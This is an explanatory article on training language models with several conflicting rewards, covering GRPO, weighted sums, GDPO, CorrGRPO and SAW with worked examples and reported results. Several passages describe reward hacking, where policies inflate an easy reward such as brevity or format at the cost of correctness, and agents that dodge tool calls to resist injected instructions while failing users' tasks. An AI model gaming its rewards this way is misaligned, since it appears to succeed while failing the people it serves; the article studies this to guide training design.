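# Conflicting rewards in language-model training: style rewards, instruction following and gated losses

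## How one model is trained on several rewards

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and writes a response by drawing one token after another. Before release, developers adjust these probabilities to get responses that are correct and brief, follow instructions, have a good tone, and make tool calls that a program can execute. In the later part of training, they score responses on each of these goals with a number called a reward, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Rewards can conflict, so training that raises one may lower another.

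### A running example

Suppose a developer has told a coding assistant inside an editor to answer in one plain paragraph, without headings or lists. A user reports that a test of a date function fails and asks for a fix. The assistant must first call a tool by writing a structured string that names a file, the lines to replace and the new text. After a program makes the edit, the assistant writes its reply. The whole sequence of text and tool calls is one rollout.

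Each rollout gets a score on three reward terms. Task success is 1 if the tests pass at the end and 0 otherwise. Instruction following is 1 if the final reply is a single plain paragraph and 0 otherwise. Style is a score from 0 to 1 that a second language model gives the reply for clarity and warmth. The scores below are invented.

| Rollout | Task success | Instruction following | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
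| A: correct edit, one curt paragraph | 1 | 1 | 0.3 |
| B: correct edit, reply with headings and bullets | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| C: no tool call, one friendly paragraph | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| D: malformed tool call, bulleted list of guesses | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

### Three ways of training

In supervised fine-tuning, developers raise the probability of each token in finished responses, called demonstrations, given the tokens before it. The loss is the negative log-probability of the demonstration, $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy with weights $\theta$, $x$ is the prompt and $y_t$ is the token at position $t$. For *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek fine-tuned a model on 776,000 mathematical examples. A demonstration for the coding assistant would contain a correct edit followed by a good plain paragraph, so its writer would already have reconciled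 the separate goals.

In the usual procedure for preference training, described in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026), people see two responses to a prompt $x$ and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a network that outputs a single number $R_\psi(x,y)$ for each response $y$. They use the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ to $\sigma(R_\psi(x,y_w) - R_\psi(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs. With either method, a person choosing between two responses weighs format and tone against instruction following in a single choice, and the data do not record which of them decided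 it.

Reinforcement learning works on responses that the policy writes itself. The goal is to maximise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]$. Nobody can sum over all possible responses, but the identity $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ turns the gradient into an average over sampled ones. This is the policy-gradient formula:

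$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[A(x,y) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big]$$

The advantage $A(x,y)$ is the reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward for that prompt. Subtracting the baseline makes the gradient estimate less noisy. It leaves the expected gradient unchanged if the baseline does not depend on the sampled response, because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ averages to zero under the policy. A positive advantage raises the probability of the response and a negative one lowers it.

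In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek describes the standard recipe as fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning, then distillation. It credits essentially all of its recent gains to better training data and environments, including reward signals, and calls its optimization procedure unremarkable.

### One step of GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, is one way to get the advantage. The older algorithm PPO trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to estimate the baseline. GRPO uses the policy's other attempts at the same prompt. One step goes as follows:

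1. The policy writes a group of $G$ rollouts for one prompt. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per question; *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) used 8.
2. A scorer gives each rollout a reward $R_i$.
3. The algorithm standardises the rewards within the group, $\hat{A}_i = (R_i - \mu_G)/\sigma_G$, where $\mu_G$ and $\sigma_G$ are the group's mean and standard deviation.
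4. It raises or lowers the probability of every token that the policy wrote in rollout $i$, in proportion to $\hat{A}_i$.

With task success as the only reward, the four rollouts in the table score 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes every token of rollout B more probable, including the forbidden bullets, and every token of rollout C less probable, even though its paragraph has exactly the form that the developer asked for. *FIPO* (2026) describes this as uniform credit, meaning that each step receives the same advantage whatever it contributed to the outcome. If all four rollouts had passed the tests, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing from the group.

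The full objective adds a safeguard against large steps and a penalty for drift:

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{avg}_{i}\,\operatorname{avg}_{t}\,c_{i,t}\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad c_{i,t} = \min\big(r_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \bar{r}_{i,t}\hat{A}_i\big)$$

The inner average is over the tokens of one rollout, and the outer average is over the rollouts in the group. The ratio $r_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current weights divided by its probability when the policy sampled it, and $\bar{r}_{i,t}$ is that ratio clipped to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. Once a token's probability has moved in the rewarded direction by more than the fraction $\varepsilon$, clipping removes the gain in the objective from moving it further in that round.

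### The penalty for drift

The last term compares the policy with a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy from the end of fine-tuning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over responses sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the policy moves towards responses that are improbable under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty; *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04.

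GRPO keeps the KL penalty out of the advantage and differentiates it directly. Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer*, a documentation page for its open-source training library, describes a related algorithm that subtracts the penalty from the reward, $r_i = R_i - \beta\,\text{KL}$, so the penalty trades off against the other terms inside the advantage. The reference model can also change during training. DeepSeek's researchers periodically replaced it with the latest policy when they trained *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

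Some runs omit the penalty. Shen and colleagues cite DAPO, a GRPO variant for long reasoning, whose designers dropped it because they expected the policy to move far from its starting point. *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* also set the penalty's coefficient to 0.0. Shen and colleagues call the penalty the standard structural bound on reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward while doing worse at what it was meant to measure. Omitting the penalty matters more when the reward has several parts, because there is less to stop the policy from pushing a badly chosen style term to its extreme.

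### Where reward terms come from

The simplest source of reward is a verifier, a program that checks a condition. In *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* (2026), a coding agent gets an outcome reward of 1 if its final patch passes both the tests that failed because of the bug and the tests that guard against new faults, and 0 otherwise. The success term in the running example and the check for a single paragraph work the same way. The second source is a learned reward model, which is useful when a program can't check the condition, as with tone.

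The third is a model judge, a language model that grades a response, often against a rubric of written criteria. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) trained a small model on about 900 instruction-following tasks, each with 10 to 40 criteria from human experts, and used GPT-5-mini to check responses against each criterion. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek uses rules and test cases where they suffice and has replaced conventional reward models with a judge that reasons from rubrics before it scores.

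Each source of reward fails differently. Shen and colleagues describe verifiers as precise in their domain but brittle outside it, where a policy can satisfy the rule without solving the task. Reward models become unreliable as training pushes the policy towards text unlike the data they were trained on. Judges can overrate long or flattering answers and grade inconsistently. A developer who combines a test suite with a style judge is therefore adding scores that differ considerably in reliability.

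### Why developers stack them

A model trained on a single reward can get worse at whatever that reward doesn't measure. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) shows this for long factual answers. Training on factual grounding alone raised grounding fastest, but coverage of the points a good answer should contain stayed at or below the untrained model's level. Training on coverage alone raised coverage sharply while grounding collapsed. In early grounding-only runs on one model, responses shrank within a few training steps, because a shorter answer has fewer sentences that could be unsupported.

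The usual method is scalarisation, which combines the separate rewards into one number, most often by a weighted sum $R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k R_k(x,y)$. For research agents that search the web and write reports, *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) used weights of 0.5 for a rubric score, 0.2 each for format and citation quality, and 0.1 for sufficient use of the search tools. Extra terms can also be added later, to the advantages. *Long-Horizon RL Needs Muon* computes penalties for long turns and tool errors, limits their sum to between −0.25 and 0.25, and adds it to the advantages of the tokens in that turn. Other designs include a term only when a condition is met, such as giving style points only to rollouts that pass the tests.

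Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a commercial coding agent close to the running example. In addition to the main reward for solving the task, Cursor applies rewards for coding style and communication, and penalties for poor tool calls, such as creating to-do items and leaving them unfinished. A length penalty increases with tokens, tool calls and turns. At total effort $x$, it grows at a rate of $(1+kx)^{-q}$, where $k$ and $q$ are settings, so an unnecessary step is penalised more on an easy task than late in a long one. The list of rewards grew during training, as Cursor could add another behaviour reward when the model began to leave long reasoning in code comments or use only the terminal.

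Adding more reward terms does not reliably help. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) compared combinations of rewards on two code models. Dream-Coder seldom earned the main reward. It scored 3.6 on the LiveCodeBench benchmark when trained on that reward alone and 11.1 when trained with the full set of extra terms. For DiffuCoder, the main reward was already informative, and extra terms could lower accuracy on hard problems.

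DeepSeek has partly moved away from training a model on mixed rewards in a single run. For *DeepSeek-V4*, it trained more than ten specialists, each with prompts and rewards for its own domain. It then trained a final model to match the specialists' token probabilities on text the final model had generated. DeepSeek says this largely avoids the performance losses common in mixed reinforcement learning. Rewards can still conflict within a specialist, though, because the reasoning specialists had length penalties alongside their task rewards.

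### Three senses of conflict

Writers use "conflict" for situations that call for different remedies.

Two terms may be incompatible, so that no response scores well on both. Suppose the style judge's rubric allows at most 0.3 for a plain paragraph and 0.9 for a reply with headings and bullets. If both replies follow a correct edit, the paragraph earns $w_I + 0.3\,w_S$ from the instruction and style terms, while the formatted reply earns nothing from the instruction term and $0.9\,w_S$ from the style term. The paragraph wins only if $w_I$ exceeds $0.6\,w_S$, so the weights only determine which term scores badly. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) gives a formal account of what can go wrong here. The combined reward is at fault when every policy that maximises it does worse on the true criterion than some policy with a lower combined score. This can happen even if no single term is defective.

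A different problem arises when a response could satisfy every term but one term is far easier to earn. Suppose the style judge is fair to paragraphs again, so that a correct edit with a warm, plain paragraph would score near the top on every term, but the date bug is so hard that only one rollout in fifty fixes it. In a group of eight, the chance that none does is $0.98^8$, about 85 per cent. Task success is then 0 for the whole group and contributes nothing once GRPO subtracts the mean, while standardising can magnify whatever differences remain. Rollout C, which has a friendly paragraph above an unfixed bug, then scores highest. With 64 rollouts the chance of no success falls to about 27 per cent, so more sampling helps here, though it could not help when the terms were incompatible.

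Two losses can also conflict in their updates. This happens when their gradients point in opposing directions, so that a small step that lowers one loss raises the other. If we standardise each term separately over the four rollouts in the table, rollout A has an advantage of +1 for instruction following and, because it is curt, about −1.5 for style. The instruction-following term then raises the probability of every token in the rollout, while the style term lowers the probability of the same tokens, including those of the correct edit. The two terms are still compatible, since a slightly warmer paragraph would satisfy both. Whether the gradients oppose each other depends on the current weights and the sampled rollouts, so it can change during training. Even incompatible terms may improve together for a while if the policy starts out bad at both.

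## Adding rewards together: weights, normalisation and the easier reward

When two reward terms conflict, a developer can adjust their weights in the sum, but in practice some balances can't be reached with any weights. GRPO also rescales the weighted sum before using it, and on many prompts the rescaling cancels the effect of the weights.

### What a weighted sum cannot express

Suppose the developer in the running example has given the assistant several instructions about its replies, and the instruction score is now the share of them that a reply follows. The policy has learned three kinds of reply, with these invented scores:

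| Reply | Instruction following | Style |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Warm | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Balanced | 0.55 | 0.55 |

If instruction following has weight $w$ and style has weight $1-w$, the strict reply earns $0.2+0.8w$, the warm reply earns $1-0.8w$, and the balanced reply earns 0.55 whatever $w$ is. At $w=0.5$ the strict and warm replies both earn 0.6, and at any other weight one of them earns more than 0.6. The balanced reply therefore never earns the highest reward, even though a developer might well prefer it to the other two.

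Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning describe this with the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option dominates. One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every term and better on at least one. According to *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), a developer who always wants more of every term can ignore everything off the front. None of the three replies dominates another, so all three are on the front. On a plot of the two scores, however, the balanced reply lies just inside the line that joins the other two, and a weighted sum can select only points on the outer edge, called the convex hull. The survey gives an example of a policy that is also on the front but not on the hull.

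Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, called this limitation fundamental and argued for systems that produce a set of policies approximating the front. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared algorithms in small discrete environments and found that scalarisation functions often approximate the front poorly. A developer who will release one model has less use for a set of policies, so the choice of a single reward still matters for language models.

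How much the developer loses by using a weighted sum depends on whether average scores or individual replies matter. A policy that gives the strict reply half the time and the warm reply the other half has average scores of (0.6, 0.6), which beats the balanced reply on both terms. If only averages matter, the developer loses nothing. But a user sees one reply at a time, and every reply from that policy is either cold or disobeys the instruction.

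The multi-objective literature has two criteria for these two points of view. Let $\mathbf{R}$ be the list of scores for one response and $u$ a utility function that turns the list into one number:

$$\text{scalarised expected returns (SER)} = u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{R}]\big), \qquad \text{expected scalarised returns (ESR)} = \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{R})\big]$$

If $u$ is the lower of the two scores, the alternating policy gets 0.6 under SER and 0.2 under ESR. The balanced policy gets 0.55 under both, so the two criteria rank the policies in opposite orders. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) illustrates ESR with a treatment plan that trades a cure against side effects, because each patient cares about their own outcome, not the average patient's. With a weighted sum, the two criteria always agree, since the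 average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. A developer who wants every reply to be acceptable therefore needs a utility that is not a weighted sum.

*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) warns that many reinforcement-learning methods can't optimise ESR. They rely on the Bellman equation, which splits a total into the immediate reward and the value of what follows. A non-linear utility of the total doesn't split that way. GRPO doesn't use that equation. It scores complete rollouts, so a developer can use the lower of the two scores as the reward. The product of the scores would also work here, because it gives the balanced reply 0.30 and the others 0.20. Unlike the lower score, the product also gives credit for improving the better score.

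When a rollout has several turns, the result can depend on whether the rewards are combined before or after adding across turns. Suppose one turn scores (1, 0) on two rewards and the next scores (0, 1). Taking the lower score of each turn and then adding gives 0, while adding first and then taking the lower total gives 1. *It's a matter of timescale* (2026) calls the turn-by-turn version returns of scalarised rewards and notes that it treats each step as a separate trade-off. This version would suit a rule that every message must obey, but would wrongly penalise an agent that spends one turn on a terse tool call and the next on a friendly explanation.

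### What standardisation removes

The previous section standardised GRPO's four rollouts using a standard deviation that divides the sum of squared deviations by $G$. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the sample standard deviation, which divides by $G-1$, and the worked figures from here on do the same. Two passes and two failures then give advantages of ±0.87 instead of ±1.

For example, a group with one strict, one warm and one balanced reply might receive rewards of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.55 at equal weights. Standardising these rewards gives advantages of 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, which turns a gap of 0.05 into a strong push away from the balanced reply.

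The advantages stay the same if we add a constant to every reward in a group or multiply every reward by the same positive number. Liu and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, show that this can lose information when the reward has several terms. Suppose a group has two rollouts and the reward has two yes-or-no terms, so each rollout can total 0, 1 or 2. Totals of 0 and 1 become advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2. A rollout that satisfies both terms therefore gets the same advantage over a complete failure as a rollout that satisfies only one. A group of two is the extreme case, because normalisation keeps only the order of the rollouts. In a group of four, totals of 0, 0, 1 and 2 become advantages of −0.78, −0.78, 0.26 and 1.31, which keeps the relative spacing and loses only the overall size.

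Adding the rewards also loses information about which ones an answer earned. If the terms have equal weight, a correct but long answer and a wrong but short one both total 1. GRPO gives them the same advantage, and no step after the addition can separate them.

Standardisation can also cancel a weight. Suppose none of four rollouts is correct and one of them is short, with a weight of $w$ on brevity. The rewards are $w$, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is $w/4$ and their standard deviation is $w/2$, so the short answer's advantage is

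$$\frac{w - w/4}{w/2} = 1.5$$

whether $w$ is 1 or 0.001. The weight matters again once another term varies within the group. If one of the other three rollouts is correct and $w$ is 0.1, the correct one gets 1.49 and the short, wrong one gets −0.36. So a small weight on brevity works as intended on prompts that the policy sometimes solves and has no effect on prompts that it never solves. With the hard date bug from the previous section, about 85 per cent of groups of eight contain no correct rollout. In any of those groups with a mixture of short and long answers, GRPO pushes towards the short ones at full strength.

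One response is to drop the division and use the reward minus the group mean, as DeepSeek-V3.2 and the GRPO variant Dr. GRPO do. The short answer above would then get an advantage of $0.75w$, and totals of 0 and 1 would give different advantages from totals of 0 and 2. Liu and colleagues counted how many distinct sets of advantages each rule can produce as groups grow, and found that dropping the division adds only a few. Dropping it also caused a new failure in their training runs.

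### Normalising each term separately

GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, changes the order of operations. It standardises each term within the group first, then adds the results with their weights:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{R_{k,i} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the group's mean and standard deviation on term $k$. A final step standardises $A_i$ over all the rollouts in the training batch, so that the updates don't grow as developers add terms. Without this step, some runs failed to converge.

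In the two-rollout example, a rollout that satisfies one more term than the other now gets 0.71, and one that satisfies two more gets 1.41. The weights also still have an effect. If no rollout is correct and one is short, the short one gets $1.5w$ before the final step, and that step doesn't cancel $w$ as long as correctness varies somewhere else in the batch.

GDPO gives zero advantages in one example where Liu and colleagues say they would be non-zero. Three rollouts score 1, 1 and 0 on one term and 0, 0 and 1 on another, so every total is 1 and GRPO gives no learning signal. GDPO standardises each term separately, which gives 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first term and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second. At equal weights, these add up to zero for every rollout. The same happens with any two yes-or-no terms whose total is the same for every rollout. With three terms, the cancellation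 need not be exact.

### GDPO on tool calls

In the first experiment, Liu and colleagues trained two small Qwen models, which are open models from Alibaba, to call tools, using 4,000 requests with known correct calls. The format reward was 1 if the output had all the required fields in the right order and 0 otherwise. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names, parameter names and parameter values matched the right answer. They trained for 100 steps with four rollouts per request, repeated each run five times, and tested the models on version 3 of the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool calls.

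| Model and method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
| 1.5B, GRPO without the division | 29.26% | 0% |
| 1.5B, GDPO | 32.81% | 80.66% |
| 3B, before training | 31.90% | 58.37% |
| 3B, GRPO | 39.20% | 81.64% |
| 3B, GDPO | 40.87% | 82.23% |

GDPO was ahead on both measures at both model sizes (1.5 and 3 billion parameters), though its lead on format was only 0.6 points for the larger model. Its progress on format during training also varied more from run to run.

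The run without the division learned correctness about as well as GDPO during training but never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to instability. The ranges of the two terms may also have contributed, since correctness spans six points and format spans one. When all four rollouts are equally wrong, ordinary GRPO scales up a difference in format until it is as large as a difference in correctness would be. Without the division, the format difference stays small beside the correctness differences in other groups. If so, the rescaling that cancels a deliberately small weight also allowed a term with a small range to have any effect.

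### Accuracy against length

The tension between the reward terms is more obvious in the second experiment. Liu and colleagues trained three reasoning models on 40,000 competition mathematics problems for 500 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem. A response received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for using at most 4,000 tokens, whether or not the answer was correct.

On the smallest model, both methods brought the length score to its maximum within about 100 steps, and accuracy fell while they did so. GDPO then recovered the lost accuracy and continued to improve. GRPO recovered less, and after about 400 steps its accuracy began to fall again while its longest responses grew sharply. On AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, the final models compare as follows, with the share of responses over the limit in brackets:

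| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Every trained model was less accurate on AIME than before training, but the drop was smaller with GDPO than with GRPO. On easier problem sets the differences in accuracy were small, and GDPO was not always more accurate. For example, the 7B model scored 94.1% on the MATH benchmark with GRPO and 93.9% with GDPO, and Qwen3-4B scored 85.2% with GRPO and 84.3% with GDPO on AMC, an easier competition. GDPO produced fewer over-length responses in all of these comparisons, including AIME.

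### Lowering the weight on length

If a length term lowers accuracy, a developer would naturally reduce its weight. Liu and colleagues tried this on the 7B model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and reducing the weight on length in steps. They then repeated the sweep with a conditioned length term, which gave a reward of 1 only if the response was both short and correct. Each cell shows AIME accuracy, then the share of responses over the length limit.

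| Weight on length | GRPO, plain | GDPO, plain | GRPO, conditioned | GDPO, conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50.2% / 2.1% | 53.1% / 0.2% | 53.3% / 29.2% | 57.7% / 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% / 2.5% | 54.4% / 1.5% | 55.5% / 38.3% | 56.0% / 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% / 2.3% | 53.8% / 0.8% | 56.5% / 43.8% | 57.7% / 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% / 4.9% | 54.7% / 3.9% | 56.8% / 51.2% | 57.7% / 32.8% |

Halving the plain weight barely changed how often the model exceeded the limit. Over-length responses became clearly more common only at a weight of 0.25, and still stayed below 5%, compared with 85.6% before training. Accuracy under GRPO rose with each reduction in the weight, by 3.1 points in total, but never reached the untrained model's 55.4%.

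The cancelling of weights can't fully explain this, because GDPO preserves the weights and its responses stayed short too. Liu and colleagues attribute it to the difference in difficulty, since a policy often maximises the easier reward whatever its weight. At full weight, the length score reached its maximum in about a fifth of the run, at least on the smallest model, which suggests that halving the weight would still leave plenty of time to reach it. *Multi-Reward Hacking* reports the same limit on reweighting in its experiments, where a lower auxiliary weight delayed the collapse of correctness but didn't prevent it.

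Making the length reward conditional on a correct answer had a much larger effect. With GDPO at equal weights, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model, while over-length answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Short, wrong answers now earned nothing, so a group with no correct answers did not train the model to be brief. With GRPO, the same change raised accuracy by 3.1 points, but over-length answers rose to 29.2%. As expected, long responses now became steadily more common under both methods as the length reward's weight was lowered.

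The gain on AIME needs some caution because the 2024 competition has only 30 problems, so 4.6 points is between one and two of them. Each score does average 16 attempts per problem. Across all five problem sets, conditioning raised GDPO's average accuracy from 68.8% to 70.4%, but it also raised the over-length share from 0.2% to 4.9%. A product with a strict length limit might still be better off with the plain term.

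### Three terms for code

Liu and colleagues also trained the 7B model on 24,000 programming problems. The main term was the share of test cases a program passed. The length term applied only to programs that passed every test, and an optional third term gave 1 to code that ran without errors.

With two reward terms, GDPO passed more tests than GRPO on all four benchmarks. It led by 2.6 points on CodeContests and 3.3 on Taco, with responses of similar length. With the third term added, the pass rates were nearly the same, but GDPO had fewer errors and fewer long responses. On CodeContests, 2.5% of GDPO's programs failed to run, compared with 3.9% of GRPO's.

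Adding the third term to GDPO cut faulty programs on CodeContests from 13.2% to 2.5% and hardly changed the pass rate. On Taco, however, the pass rate fell from 48.4% to 45.1%, which eliminated GDPO's lead over two-term GRPO. A program can run without errors and still give wrong answers, and GDPO gave running without errors the same weight as passing the tests.

### When terms rise and fall together

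GRPO's divisor depends on how the terms relate to each other, as Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, point out. The variance of a sum includes the covariances between its parts:

$$\operatorname{Var}\Big(\sum_k R_k\Big) = \sum_k \sigma_k^2 + 2\sum_{k<m} \sigma_k \sigma_m \rho_{km}$$

The correlation $\rho_{km}$ is 1 when two terms rise and fall together exactly and −1 when one always falls as the other rises. If each term has a variance of 1, GRPO divides by $\sqrt{2+2\rho_{km}}$, which is 1.90 at a correlation of 0.8 and 0.63 at −0.8. A rollout whose total is 1 above the group mean therefore gets an advantage of 0.53 in the first case and 1.58 in the second. For the same lead in total reward, GRPO takes larger steps on prompts where the terms conflict.

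Hu and colleagues consider this adjustment useful and object only to its dependence on scale. In their example with three terms, the first two have a correlation of 0.98. The third is almost unrelated to them but has a much wider range. Its variance makes up 91% of the total, so the divisor depends almost entirely on that term.

CorrGRPO takes the same weighted sum, subtracts its mean, and divides by the square root of the sum of all the correlations, counting each varying term's correlation with itself as 1. For two terms, the divisor is still 1.90 or 0.63 in the cases above, but it no longer depends on the terms' scale. A term that doesn't vary within the group drops out. In the group with no correct answer and one short one, only brevity varies, so the divisor is 1 and the short answer gets $0.75w$, which depends on the weight again, as it does without the division.

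CorrGRPO is more limited than GDPO in one respect. It multiplies all of GRPO's advantages within a group by the same positive number, so it doesn't change the direction of that group's reward gradient, only how much the group counts relative to the rest of the batch and the KL penalty. It therefore can't give different advantages to a correct, long answer and a wrong, short one with the same total reward, and it can't give the balanced reply the highest advantage in its group.

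### CorrGRPO in three domains

Hu and colleagues used seven reward terms in their coding experiment. Passing every test had a weight of 0.60, similarity to a reference program 0.30, running without errors 0.25 and speed 0.20. Format, valid syntax and successful compilation had weights of 0.05 each. Several of these terms are bound to correlate, because a program has to compile before it can run and run before it can pass. The table gives the average share of problems solved on the first attempt across four benchmarks.

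| Model size | Before training | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.84% | 25.96% | 25.95% | 28.05% |
| 1.5B | 32.48% | 35.59% | 35.40% | 36.39% |
| 3B | 41.93% | 43.29% | 43.41% | 45.56% |
| 7B | 47.64% | 47.28% | 48.88% | 51.49% |

CorrGRPO had the best average at every size. GDPO and GRPO were within 0.2 points of each other on the three smaller models, so GDPO's advantage did not carry over to a reward with many overlapping terms. The largest single gain came from the 7B model on 228 held-out LeetCode problems, where CorrGRPO solved 55 (24.12%) and GRPO solved 36 (15.79%). CorrGRPO did better on this main term but worse on one that is easier to earn, with 80.70% of its programs running without errors, compared with 85.53% for GRPO.

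All three models that Hu and colleagues tested got more tool calls completely right when trained with CorrGRPO than with GRPO. The gains were 4.2, 1.4 and 1.4 points on a held-out set of only 80 examples, so each of the smaller gains may amount to a single example. On API-Bank, a separate benchmark, the gains were 1.1, 3.9 and 2.3 points.

The third domain is the clearest case of an easy reward crowding out a hard one. An agent has to complete a user's task while an attacker hides malicious instructions in the results of its tool calls. It gets one point for completing the task and another if the attacker fails. An agent can earn the second point by avoiding tools, but then it usually fails to complete the task. On Agent Security Bench, a benchmark the 7B model had not trained on, its success on ordinary tasks fell from 64.75% to 30.00% with GRPO, but only to 59.75% with CorrGRPO. A joint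 score for usefulness and security fell from 42.00% to 31.38% with GRPO and rose to 47.88% with CorrGRPO.

The other two models had smaller gains over GRPO on that benchmark, of 3.3 and 1.3 points in the joint score. In AgentDojo, the environment used for training, the smallest model improved from 60.13% to 89.62%. The largest did slightly worse with CorrGRPO, at 79.62% against 80.26%.

### Terms that stop varying

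A reward term can also become less useful during a run. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) argues that policies learn different terms at different speeds, and that a term continues to add noise when the policy has little left to learn from it. Suppose four rollouts score 0.94, 1.00, 0.97 and 0.97 on a term that the policy has almost mastered, and 0.04, 0, 0 and 0 on one that it has only begun to learn. Only the first rollout has made real progress, but the totals are 0.98, 1.00, 0.97 and 0.97, so GRPO gives the first rollout an advantage of 0 and the second an advantage of 1.41.

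GDPO doesn't solve this problem. It scales up the small differences on the mastered term to match the meaningful ones, so the first rollout gets 0.28 and the second gets 0.72 before the batch step.

Stage-aware dynamic weighting (SAW) recalculates each term's weight for every batch from the term's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. If the whole batch looked like the four rollouts above, the mastered term would get a weight of about 0.01 and the new one about 0.99. For a yes-or-no term with a success rate of $p$, the coefficient is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. That is 7 at a success rate of 2% and 0.14 at 98%, so the rule gives much more weight to terms that rarely succeed.

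SAW applies its weights to the raw rewards when combined with GRPO, and to the standardised rewards when combined with GDPO. With GRPO, standardisation can cancel the weights. If no rollout in a group is correct and one is short, the short one still gets an advantage of 1.5, however low the weight on brevity. With GDPO, a low weight reduces that advantage.

He and colleagues tested SAW with the same tool-calling data and two reward terms as the GDPO experiment, and measured accuracy on version 4 of the Berkeley leaderboard.

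| Method | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.25% | 34.57% |
| GRPO | 32.55% | 36.27% |
| GRPO with SAW | 33.53% | 36.35% |
| GDPO | 33.82% | 35.58% |
| GDPO with SAW | 34.02% | 36.62% |

SAW helped in all four comparisons, but two of the gains were 0.2 points or less. On the 3B model, GDPO alone did worse than GRPO, the reverse of the original GDPO result on the earlier version of the benchmark. In a second test, on summaries of Reddit posts, a model judge gave up to 10 points each for quality and conciseness. SAW raised the total from 18.20 to 18.80 with GRPO and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO.

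The method adds less than 3% to the time per training step, while an alternative that compares the gradients of the separate terms added between 159% and 189%. But the rule requires positive averages, so we first have to add a constant to any term that can be negative. This changes the term's coefficient of variation, so the size of the constant affects the weight. He and colleagues also tested the method only on pairs of terms.

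These experiments show that a reward term's name is a poor guide to how easy the reward is to earn. Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, warn that a format term can reach its maximum early and dilute the accuracy term. To prevent this when training a model to classify images, they also standardise each term before adding them together. In He and colleagues' tool-calling runs, correctness levelled off first, after 25 to 30 steps, and format started to improve only after that. The 1.5B model began with almost no correctly formatted outputs, so the format reward was hard to earn.

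A reward can also level off before the model has mastered the task. The 1.5B model's correctness reward had stopped rising, yet its accuracy on the benchmark after GRPO was 32.55%. SAW lowers a term's weight when its coefficient of variation is low, whether the policy has learned all it can from that term or its rollouts have become similar while still being imperfect.

### A report of failure

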